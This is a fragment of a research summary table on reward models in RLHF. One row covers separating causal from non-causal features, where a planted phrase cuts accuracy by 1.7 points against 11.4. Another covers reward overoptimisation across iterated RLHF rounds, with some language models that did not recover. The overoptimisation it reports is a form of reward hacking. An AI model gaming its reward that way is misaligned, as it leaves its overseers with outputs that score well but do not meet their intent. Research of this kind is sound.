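| Separate causal and non-causal parts (Yang and colleagues) | Features that don't cause preferences | Accuracy loss from a planted phrase of 1.7 points instead of 11.4 | Features that sway annotators without improving quality |
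| Four rounds of new comparisons (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*) | Thin data on optimized outputs | Gold reward stayed positive beyond 200 nats | A little overoptimization, and language models that didn't recover |
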